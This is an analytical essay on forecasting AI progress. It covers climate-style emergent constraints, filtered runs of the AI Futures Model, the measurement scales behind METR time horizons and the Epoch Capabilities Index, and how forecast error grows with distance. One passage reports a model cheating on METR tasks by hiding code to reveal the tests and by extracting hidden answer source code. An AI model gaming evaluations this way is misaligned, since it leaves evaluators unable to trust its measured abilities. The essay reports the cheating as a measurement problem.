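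Some of the original relations may have been coincidences. With thousands of climate variables and only a few dozen models, a researcher who searches long enough will find strong correlations by chance. Peter Caldwell and colleagues, in earlier work cited by Schlund and colleagues, found only four of 19 published constraints on climate sensitivity credible. The others relied on mechanisms that were implausible or that the researchers could not test. Caldwell's group also tested five older constraints on CMIP5, and only one still held.

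Real relations can weaken too. In the older models, most of the disagreement about sensitivity came from clouds over subtropical oceans, so observing those clouds helped to narrow the estimate. In CMIP6, clouds over the Southern Ocean also contributed to the high sensitivity of some models, and observations of subtropical clouds provide little information about this new source of disagreement. Schlund and colleagues conclude that a constraint based on one process should mainly be used to estimate that process, rather than the whole climate's sensitivity. Hall and Qu's snow constraint does this, which helps explain its success.

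The error formula does not cover these failures because it assumes the real climate follows the same line as the models, with the same scatter. Williamson and Sansom (2019), in *How Are Emergent Constraints Quantifying Uncertainty and What Do They Leave Behind?*, argue that such constraints rest on strong statistical assumptions that are hard to defend and make the uncertainty look smaller than it is.

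### Testing on data held back from the fit

A plausible mechanism is a weak safeguard, because the parts of the climate are so closely connected that scientists can partly explain many accidental correlations. Nowack and Watson-Parris (2025), in *Why all emergent constraints are wrong but some are useful*, therefore want researchers to follow standard machine learning practice and measure how well a relation predicts data that were not used to fit it.

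This is difficult with an ordinary emergent constraint, because each model supplies only one data point and there are usually 10 to 60 models. Nowack and Watson-Parris prefer controlling-factor analysis, which learns a relation from changes over time within each model. For clouds, researchers use monthly data to estimate how their effect on the Earth's heat balance depends on surface temperature and the stability of the surrounding air. They test the relation on years they left out, then on the same model's simulation of a much warmer climate. If it still holds, they replace the model's version of the relation with one estimated from observations.

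Across 52 models, the cloud feedback predicted in this way had a correlation of 0.87 with the feedback the models simulated. A similar relation for stratospheric water vapour failed in a hotter climate until the researchers predicted the logarithm of water vapour instead, so the test revealed an error that would not have shown up in the fit to past data. The method does not reduce the models' disagreement about how surface temperature and the other controlling factors will change, and the future data for the test can come only from simulations.

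Li and colleagues tested a constraint on warming itself with the kind of "perfect model" test that Brunner and colleagues used for their weights, treating simulated temperatures up to 2023 as observations. When CanESM5 stood in for the real world under high emissions, temperatures since 1851 narrowed the range of projected warming 50 years ahead by about 55 per cent, compared with 36 per cent using only temperatures since 1981. In the high-emissions tests, 92 per cent of the simulated futures fell within a range meant to contain 90 per cent.

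The temperatures from 1851 to 1900 alone, however, did not narrow the projections. The effect of greenhouse gases in those years was too small to distinguish from natural fluctuations, so the simulations contained no usable evidence about how strongly each model responds to these gases. AI research before 2025 is similarly uninformative about automation. Observations can help choose among the models only once the effect of automation is large enough to measure.

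### An invented example for AI

By late 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators were trying to measure that effect. A natural choice for x is the AI-attributable part of AI R&D acceleration, the factor by which using AI in research speeds up AI progress. In structural models, the same mechanism produces this year's speed-up and the larger ones that follow, much as snow melts by the same process in spring and over a century of warming.

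Suppose that an invented ensemble of AI models follows the line

y = 6 − 2.5x

where x is today's speed-up and y is the number of years until some milestone. A model with no speed-up today (x = 1) reaches the milestone in 3.5 years, and one with a speed-up of 1.4 reaches it in 2.5 years. Suppose also that researchers measure x as 1.7 ± 0.4, and that the models scatter around the line by 0.5 years. The central forecast is

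y = 6 − 2.5 × 1.7 = 1.75 years

and its variance is

2.5² × 0.4² + 0.5² = 1.00 + 0.25 = 1.25

The square root of 1.25 is about 1.1, so the forecast is 1.75 ± 1.1 years. Measurement error accounts for 80 per cent of the variance. If all the models lay exactly on the line, the uncertainty would fall only to 1.0 year. Halving the measurement error instead would reduce it to 0.7 years, so in this example a better measurement of the speed-up would narrow the forecast more than better models would.

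The straight line can't be right everywhere, because it puts the milestone in the past for any speed-up above 2.4. Real models would probably follow a curve, and a fitted line would then be least reliable at the high speed-ups that matter most for short forecasts.

### The filtered AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project did a calculation of this kind in November 2026, using many runs of one model instead of a line through different models. METR had just estimated how much faster AI progress had become at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used that estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI use was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

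They left the equations and parameter ranges of the AI Futures Model unchanged and kept only the runs that matched this speed-up in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027, only three months later. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given this milestone a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

The forecasters then also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, and the predicted date became later. Although a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is very fast, most runs that matched the November figure alone were accelerating even faster. Adding the May requirement removed many of those runs and favoured ones that had reached 1.7 more gradually.

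Similarly, Li and colleagues' climate projections generally improved when they used both the recent warming trend and the level of warming already reached, instead of the trend alone. For AI, a single measured speed-up provides the level, but we need an earlier one to estimate the trend, and both measurements are uncertain. If the true figure for May were 1.4, the part of the speed-up above 1 would have grown by a factor of 1.75 in six months, instead of 3.5.

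Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered on the November speed-up | February 2027 |
| Linear extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how many research tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of AI's effect on software research per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
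| Exponential extrapolation of how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The filtered model gives the earliest date, partly because it includes further automation, which the extrapolations in the table leave out, and partly because AI already has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026 in a typical surviving run. The forecasters all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher sometime in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, but they did not simply adopt the February date.

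### When filtering is legitimate

Filtering is a sound way to learn from an observation if the model's equations are roughly right and only its parameter values are uncertain. A run that badly misses the present speed-up probably has the wrong parameters, so discarding it should improve the forecast. The more runs that match, the less the forecast depends on a few unusual combinations of parameters.

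In this case, few runs matched. Even the most aggressive of the forecasters' distributions had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. When almost no runs match, the model's equations may be wrong, and the runs that do match may have reached the right number for the wrong reasons. The usual interpretation, that the filter has found the correct parameter values, may then not hold.

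An invented calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a forecaster is 80 per cent confident in a model that gave the observation a 4 per cent chance, and puts the other 20 per cent on an alternative that gave it a 20 per cent chance. After the observation, the confidence in the first model should be

(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.20) = 0.44

It has fallen from 80 to 44 per cent, but a filter applied only to the first model can't show this, because it selects the best runs within that model without comparing them with the alternative.

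Lifland and colleagues treated the result as evidence against their model and looked for changes to its parameters and structure that would explain the error. They describe this work as highly preliminary and did not reach a firm conclusion. An obvious place to look is the model's early speed-up from AI, because the new observation concerns that speed-up. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the early speed-up was weaker than in the model's predecessor, which helped make the new model's dates later.

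Climate scientists have a more cautious way to filter runs, called history matching, which statisticians first developed for simulations of oil reservoirs. Instead of looking for the runs that fit best, they discard only those that observations clearly rule out. For each run they calculate

implausibility = |observed − simulated| / √(σ_obs² + σ_model²)

The term σ_obs is the observation error, and σ_model, often called model discrepancy, is the error the scientists would expect even with the best parameter values, because the equations simplify reality. They typically discard runs with an implausibility above 3, then repeat the process with more observations. The remaining runs are only "not ruled out yet", and the method doesn't give them probabilities. If no runs remain, the scientists conclude that the model is wrong or that they underestimated one of the errors.

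With an observed speed-up of 1.7, an observation error of 0.4 and an assumed model discrepancy of 0.3, the denominator is 0.5. A run in which AI provides no speed-up has an implausibility of 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, so it is kept. Under these assumptions, the observation is too imprecise to rule out slow runs or to prove the model wrong. The true speed-up might be 1.3, which many more runs could match.

A forecaster can also combine the observation with the model's original range instead of insisting on an exact match. Li and colleagues constrain climate projections in this way. In the invented ensemble, suppose that the speed-ups are centred on 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.28, so that just under 4 per cent lie above 1.7. Weighting each source by the inverse of its variance gives

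x = (1.2/0.28² + 1.7/0.4²) / (1/0.28² + 1/0.4²) ≈ 1.36

The milestone is then about 2.6 years away, compared with 1.75 years when x is 1.7. The ten-month difference comes entirely from how much the forecaster trusts the old range. Someone who thinks the original model was badly wrong has little reason to move the estimate back towards it.

AI forecasters could also apply Schlund and colleagues' test, which checks whether the same observation has the same implication in a model with different equations. Kwa's eight-parameter model allows a rough comparison. In it, automating a share f of research tasks speeds up software progress by a factor of (1/(1 − f))^α. With α at 0.35, the top of Kwa's range, a factor of 1.7 requires an f of 78 per cent. With the earlier middle value of 1/v, the logarithm of effective compute would have to rise by another 9.5 for f to reach 99 per cent. At roughly the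 growth rates Kwa assumes, this would take three to four years, until about 2030.

Kwa's milestone differs from the Superhuman AI Researcher, and METR's estimate covers overall progress, not just software, so the dates are not directly comparable. Still, the gap between early 2027 and about 2030 suggests that much of the filtered forecast comes from the AI Futures Model's equations rather than from the observation. A constraint that held across several such models would be much stronger evidence.

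Some forecasters accept the direction of the change but not its size. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and asks why one report should shift anyone's forecast so far when the companies had already described their rapid progress. Mowshowitz also points out that past observations are noisy and that a small difference in the rate of acceleration can greatly change a forecast.

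Forecasters can test the filtered runs without waiting for the milestone, because each run also implies other things about the present. If AI had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026, the experiments it chose should have turned out about as well as that researcher's. A blind comparison of the two at an AI company would test this. If the AI did much worse, the filtered runs would have matched the speed-up for the wrong reason, and the February 2027 forecast would lose most of its support.

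## Whether benchmark scores form a scale that can be extrapolated

When AI forecasters extend a trend line, they treat every point on a capability index, or every doubling of a time horizon, as the same amount of progress. If one doubling stands for a large improvement and the next for a small one, a straight line on the chart doesn't mean steady progress. Temperature trends in climate science don't have this problem, because a rise from 10 to 11 °C is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20 to 21 °C.

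Statisticians call a scale with equal steps an interval scale. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one value is twice another. Celsius is only an interval scale. Its zero is arbitrary, so 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C. An ordinal scale, such as a league table, gives only the order.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but we wouldn't conclude that they are 50 per cent better. That conclusion would depend on how the score relates to the trait that the test measures, and how that trait relates to whatever people care about. Rough relationships can preserve the order, but distances are preserved only if both relationships are almost exact. For example, running speed has a good scale, and faster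 footballers tend to be better, but their sprint times don't show how much better.

Some calculus shows which claims are at risk. Let x be the measure and y = g(x) the true capability, where g always rises but may bend. Then

dy/dt = g′(x) × dx/dt

d²y/dt² = g″(x) × (dx/dt)² + g′(x) × d²x/dt²

The first equation implies that capability rises whenever the measure does. The second implies that growth in capability can speed up or slow down even while the measure follows a straight line, depending on how g curves. Nobody knows the shape of g, so the claim that AI progress is accelerating has much weaker support than the claim that AI is improving.

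### Where the distances in the ECI come from

In the Epoch Capabilities Index, the distances between abilities come from the S-shaped curve that converts scores into abilities. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27 to 50 per cent counts as one unit and a rise from 50 to 88 per cent as two. With a straight line, the second rise would count as only 1.65 times the first. Lewis points out that Ho and colleagues tried such a line, cut off at 0 and 100 per cent, and that it fitted the data as well as the S-curve did.

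This affects the fine detail more than the overall picture, as Lewis accepts. A more serious problem is that the tests change along with the models. Benchmark designers keep writing new tests to distinguish between current models, and the index has to link these tests into one scale. It can do this only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

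The dispute matters in practice because the index has risen faster since 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds clear acceleration in several of the four measures it compares, starting around the release of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Lewis suspects that the tests are partly responsible. Many benchmarks introduced from 2024 onwards cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. The newer benchmarks also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones, so the same gain in ability produces a larger gain in score. The only measure that showed no acceleration, WeirdML, is a single benchmark.

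Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the index is designed to correct for steeper benchmarks and may have done so properly. But it does weaken the argument from agreement, since several measures would all bend upwards together if they all moved towards tests that suit reasoning models. The critic of METR's graph in Transformer similarly objects that many of the other benchmarks used to compare time horizons across fields rely on guessed task lengths, use equally unrealistic tasks, and are targets for which AI companies train their models. Epoch AI itself says that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are hard to check.

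### Do hours escape the problem?

Lewis argues that hours are a good scale for the length of a task but a poor one for the ability to do it, even though they have equal units and a true zero. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 at 719. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, this one update would have added more capability than all previous AI research (426 minutes against 293). Any exponential trend has the same absurd implication, because each doubling adds as much as everything before it.

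Taking the logarithm of the horizon removes the absurdity, but it also flattens the steep curve. Lewis finds that the logarithm rises almost in proportion to the share of METR's tasks that a model completes, with each doubling of the horizon corresponding to about six percentage points. The exponential growth would then come mostly from how human completion times rise with difficulty. People take several times as long on a slightly harder task, so a steady gain in AI ability becomes an exponential gain in hours. Lewis cites research on human test-takers, whose completion times also vary by multiples.

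METR could not have known in advance that success would depend so regularly on task length, and Lewis accepts this as a real finding. The finding also doesn't depend much on the curve METR chose. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* notes that many different success curves give the same exponential trend. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of AI on maths and programming puzzles, compares METR's curve with one in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves rank the models nearly the same and give horizons of the same order of magnitude. The study still warns against treating horizons as constants of a model, because they depend on the tasks and on the people who set the times.

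Defenders of extrapolation can also say that it doesn't need a scale with equal steps. If mercury rises regularly in an unmarked tube, an observer can predict when it will reach a scratch on the glass. Lewis answers that a forecaster still has to explain why reaching the mark, here a one-month horizon, would change anything. Both points seem right, because a regular series can be a good guide to its own future values even if nobody knows what difference reaching them would make.

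### Equal multiples of task length

Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested part of this argument in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's 228 tasks and the results of 26 AIs. They wrote the chance p that an AI completes a task of length t as

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × f(log t)

Here α is the AI's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty for an AI. METR assumes that f is a straight line, so each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a single spline for all the AIs. A spline is a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and theirs could bend anywhere but never fall.

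The curve was nearly straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat, meaning that tasks that take a person half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To check that the bend was real, the statisticians repeatedly hid about a fifth of the 79 families of related tasks, fitted the curve to the rest, and predicted the hidden results. The spline beat the straight line on all 12 of their scores. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which were mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs, the two methods gave nearly the same success curves.

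Nguyen and Fithian also fitted a fuller model that gives every task its own difficulty, because tasks of equal length are not equally hard. Its ability scale has equal steps in the sense that a given gain in ability, α, adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on every task. Once rescaled to match METR's chart, these abilities accounted for 99.6 per cent of the variation in METR's log horizons. METR's chart is therefore a very accurate measure of ability on METR's tasks, although it is slightly inaccurate as a chart of time horizons.

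This partly answers Lewis, because the slope of METR's line has a definite meaning as a steady gain in the log-odds of completing tasks like these. Lewis anticipated such a scale but calls it "the right ruler for the wrong thing", because it measures success on the test rather than skill at the work the test represents. Lewis also doubts that the scale's steps are equal across the suite. The shortest quarter of METR's tasks are mostly single actions, while the longer ones need many actions in a row, so a small gain in reliability may raise success on long tasks more sharply. In that case, steady progress would appear to speed up as models moved from short tasks to long ones.

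### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Nguyen and Fithian took METR's human times as given. ErnestScribbler found that errors in those times can change the horizons a lot but the doubling time very little, because an error common to all tasks doesn't change the trend's slope.

An error that grows with task length changes the slope, but the size of the change depends on where the error lies. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa says that the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If METR's times were right for the shortest tasks and drifted gradually upwards to double the true times for the longest, one of those 13.3 doublings would be spurious, and the true doubling time would be only about 8 per cent longer than the measured one. If the whole error instead arose between 4 and 16 hours, one of only two doublings would be spurious, and the true doubling time over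 that range would be twice the measured one.

The recent trend is less secure than the long-run trend. Kwa reports that a colleague, Tom Cunningham, is concerned that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, because it has human times for few of its longest tasks. Replacing missing times with estimates adds a lot of noise. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, recalls hearing that for tasks that had both, only about 60 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured times.

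Barry mentioned this in a debate over 80 per cent horizons that began with Moss (2026), *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. Moss argued that these horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. Suppose an AI's chances of completing three one-hour tasks are 95, 80 and 20 per cent. Its chance on the middle task is 80 per cent, but its average is only 65 per cent, so it would need shorter tasks to average 80 per cent. METR had reported an 80 per cent horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Moss estimated 0.8 minutes.

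Kwa replied that METR fits its curve to all tasks of a given length, so the hard ones already pull the curve down. Moss accepted that the original description of METR's method was wrong but stood by the lower figures. Barry's own analysis gave 80 per cent horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspects that Moss's horizons are so short because Moss's analysis treats errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. The tenfold overstatement is therefore unproven, but the specialists' estimates of how long a task an AI can do reliably differ by more than a factor of ten.

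They agree much better on the slope, as Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months is close to METR's recent figures. But forecasting a date also requires the level. In Moss's calculations, the stricter definition delays a one-month horizon at 80 per cent success by 11 to 20 months, depending on the shape of the trend.

### What happens when the tasks run out

The level also becomes harder to measure as models improve. To find where an AI's success falls to 50 per cent, METR needs enough tasks that the AI fails. Kwa says the error bars used to be about a factor of two in each direction. For Claude Opus 4.5 they ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and for Opus 4.6 from about 5 to 66 hours. The Opus 4.6 interval spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the latest doubling time.

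The intervals become so wide because there are few long tasks. Even the enlarged suite of METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. For a rough calculation, suppose they all took exactly eight hours. With β at 0.6, an AI with a 12-hour horizon would complete 56 per cent of them, or about 17, and one with a 24-hour horizon would complete 66 per cent, or about 20. Chance alone would produce a difference of about three tasks, so results on the long tasks would barely distinguish the two AIs.

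Small decisions in the analysis can have large effects. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the fitting procedure. Correcting it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent but affected earlier ones less. The shape of the curve can also produce odd results. Lewis reports that editing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed lowers its 50 per cent horizon by about a quarter. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50 per cent at a shorter task length. Nguyen and Fithian largely avoid this by giving all AIs the same steepness, so that an additional success raises an AI's estimated ability.

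Cheating makes the count of successes uncertain. METR (2026) began to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating by this model more often than by any other public model it had run in the same software.

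### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR responded to saturation by adding much longer tasks in its update of 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) had already described MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI agents have to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing its source code. Agents completed versions of this task that would take people weeks.

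The longer tasks let METR keep measuring, but they also raise Lewis's problem of joining tests end to end. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why new, longer tasks should follow the nearly straight relation between length and difficulty that they found for tasks of up to about 30 hours. Difficulty could flatten again somewhere above that length, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes. The horizon would then rise quickly for a while even if the models improved only a little.

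METR also added open-ended tasks that depend on judgement, chosen because they matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, the staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had used a similar task, based on a collection of rated conceptual arguments, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September. No program can check such answers, so METR relies on human ratings.

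The models are improving at this work too. Newsroom America reports that METR rates the newest, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" in evaluation design, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". METR's staff found none of the designs useful, so the bar is presumably lower than usefulness. In Faisal's less favourable account, no model clears the bar on judgement-heavy work. Grades like these rank the models, but they don't show how far apart two grades are or how long the next step will take. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

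Companies can use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train models on any task that a computer can mark. As Kwa points out, this makes it very hard for METR to build an automatically marked test that doesn't overstate performance on real work. METR (2026) considered Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks with checkable results, mainly because it did well in a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

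Two companies' own work shows a similar gap. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks set by its employees than on METR's original suite, though those tasks were also harder. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

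### Order, slope and distance

A large difference between two models in the ECI or in time horizon is good evidence that the higher-scoring model is better at the kind of work the tests cover. Small differences are much weaker evidence, and Kwa sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10 or 20 per cent above the previous best.

The scale also gives a meaningful slope for software tasks that a computer can mark. With β at 0.6 and a doubling every 3.6 months, a model's odds of completing a given task rise about fourfold in a year. If today's best model has a 20 per cent chance at the task, next year's should have about 50 per cent. Anyone can check that forecast by running the models on the tasks, and it would be useful even if Lewis were right that general capability can't be measured.

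The same slope may not exist for other kinds of work. A horizon makes sense only where longer tasks are harder for AI, which isn't true everywhere. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, didn't predict whether a model would succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite a broad study of economically relevant tasks in which how long a task takes humans was also a poor predictor. METR did find horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen, but they were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

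Claims about the distance to a real-world threshold, such as automating a research team, have the least support because they require converting hours of task length into effects on the work. Kwa says that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to sort out. Converting horizons into a research speed-up would require records of how long people spend instructing the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves. Lewis would rather extrapolate economic measures such as revenue and employment. These respond slowly and are affected by many things besides AI, but a forecaster doesn't have to explain why a doubling of unemployment would matter.

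## How far ahead a benchmark trend can be carried

A forecast of the success rate on a software task in 2031 relies on the slope staying the same for five years, compared with one year for a forecast of next year's rate. AI benchmarks are too new to show how quickly such forecasts lose accuracy the further ahead they reach, but researchers have tested the same method on older technologies.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n:

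y(t + 1) = y(t) + μ + n

The shocks are permanent. After an unusually good year, progress continues from the new level instead of falling back to an old trend line. A forecaster who has seen m yearly changes takes their average as the drift and projects it forward from the latest value. The forecast for τ years ahead then has two sources of error:

error = τ × (μ − estimated μ) + the sum of the next τ shocks

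If the shocks have a standard deviation of K, the second part has a variance of K²τ. The estimated drift has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying its error by τ multiplies the variance by τ². Together,

variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

With m = 10, the bracket is 2 + 4/10 = 2.4 for a forecast two years ahead and 10 + 100/10 = 20 for one ten years ahead. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it grows by a factor of √(20/2.4) ≈ 2.9. The two terms in the bracket are equal when τ = m. Beyond that, the error in the drift dominates, and the typical error grows almost in proportion to τ.

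The average of m yearly changes is the last value minus the first, divided by m, so the values in between don't affect it. Under this model, ten AI models released within one year provide little more evidence about the slope than the first and last of them. A longer record does help. For a forecast five years ahead, the bracket falls from 17.5 with two years of data to 9.2 with six, provided the drift was constant.

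### A test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. For every possible past date, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

The errors grew with distance as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, and the model matched the data once it allowed for this. Forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast. Longer records gave better forecasts, at least up to 16 years of data. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or sharply enough to make the forecasts useless.

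Leaving out the 13 technologies without clear improvement made the test easier. One of them was nuclear electricity, and a forecaster in its early years could not have known that its cost would rise.

The technologies that improved faster were also noisier, with one year's noise about three-quarters of one year's improvement. Errors can therefore be expressed as months of progress, which gives a rough idea of what to expect for AI. With a six-year record, like METR's from 2019 to 2025, and the doubled squared errors, the typical error is about 14 months of progress for a forecast one year ahead, 21 months for two years and 39 months for five. Time horizons have grown faster than any of the 53 costs fell, so applying these figures to them means extrapolating beyond the data.

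The error shrinks relative to the expected progress as the forecast extends further ahead, from 14 months on 12 months of expected progress to 39 months on 60. The formula therefore gives no date beyond which a trend is useless. That limit comes from the possibility that the drift itself changes, which the formula leaves out.

Adding a cause of progress to a forecast does not always make it more accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time alone with forecasts based on cumulative production, which assume that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In the vast majority of cases, both were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount, as one would expect if production grew steadily, because time and production would then carry nearly the same information. Similarly, a structural model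 of AI can do much better than trend extrapolation only when one of its inputs, such as computing power, departs from its own trend.

### Curves that agree about the past

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested the assumption of a constant slope by fitting eight curves to results from 2023 onwards on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of maths benchmarks, and WeirdML. The slowest curve was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models.

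To compare the curves, Epoch AI fitted them to the earliest results and scored their predictions of later ones, then repeated this, adding one result each time. Its main score was the typical error over the following six months. On every measure except WeirdML, the two separate lines did best overall, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML a single line did best, but only about a year of data predated reasoning models, so a change of slope would have been hard to detect.

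Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted individual measures about as well as the two lines, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate. The two lines also benefit from hindsight, since nobody could have fitted the second one in the summer of 2024. The longest forecasts in the comparison covered 12 months, so a good score is little evidence about which curve to trust for a five-year forecast.

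*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports the same problem. Moss fitted four curves to METR's results, and they fit about equally well: exponential growth, two kinds of faster-than-exponential growth, and an S-curve with a ceiling. The exponential curve reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028, and the quadratic one, which accelerates, reaches it in November 2027. (Judging by the dates, this is a month of round-the-clock hours.) For a horizon of 125 years, which Moss takes as a possible threshold for automating coding, the dates are July 2032 and December 2029, so the gap between these two curves grows from 10 months to 31. The S-curve almost never reaches either threshold.

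Moss's 95 per cent interval for the 125-year date under exponential growth runs from June 2031 to October 2033. It excludes the quadratic curve's central date because an interval calculated from one curve doesn't account for the risk that the curve is wrong.

Moss's dates imply that both curves start at about 2.8 doublings a year, and that the quadratic one then gains roughly 0.8 doublings a year with every year that passes. The table shows how much the time horizon would grow under these two curves, under a return to METR's original trend, and under the accelerating curve from the first *AI 2027* model:

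| Curve | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 207 days | 3.4-fold | 12-fold | 450-fold |
| Doubling every 4.3 months | 7-fold | 48-fold | 16,000-fold |
| Quadratic | 9-fold | 145-fold | 16 million-fold |
| First doubling takes 4.3 months, each later one 10 per cent less than the last | 9-fold | 215-fold | Infinite after 3.6 years |

The exponential and quadratic curves differ by a factor of 1.3 after one year, 3 after two years and 1,000 after five. The gap after t years is 0.4t² doublings. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 3.6 doublings wide, and the gap takes about two years to reach half that width. With measurements this imprecise, a forecaster could follow the wrong curve for two years without noticing.

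New data can quickly rule out some curves. In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* argued that growth might soon level off, because an S-curve fitted to METR's time horizons was steepest on 6 June 2025. A symmetrical S-curve levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. METR had measured horizons of about two hours for the best models around that date, so the ceiling should be about four hours. That same month, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and even the lower end of the interval was above five hours.

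The fit minimised errors in hours instead of log hours, so a few recent models largely determined the curve's shape. The failure of this curve doesn't rule out an S-curve with a much higher ceiling, which would look exponential until it neared its midpoint.

### Five years of scored forecasts

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group started a contest in which professional forecasters predicted benchmark scores for each of the next four years. Steinhardt (2022) scored the first round in *AI forecasting one year in*. The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 6.9 per cent when the contest began, so the forecasters had almost no trend to extend.

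Later exercises had more data. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, most of them early in their careers and expecting rapid progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared their own scenario with what happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October, including some Todd made in August 2025 as a member of a forecasting panel.

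| Benchmark and date | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | Contest | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams), June 2022 | Contest | 57.1% | About 68% |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 85% | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | Survey of 421 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | Survey of 421 | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | Survey of 421 | 60% | 72.6% |
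| FrontierMath (very hard maths), end of 2025 | Survey of 421 | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |

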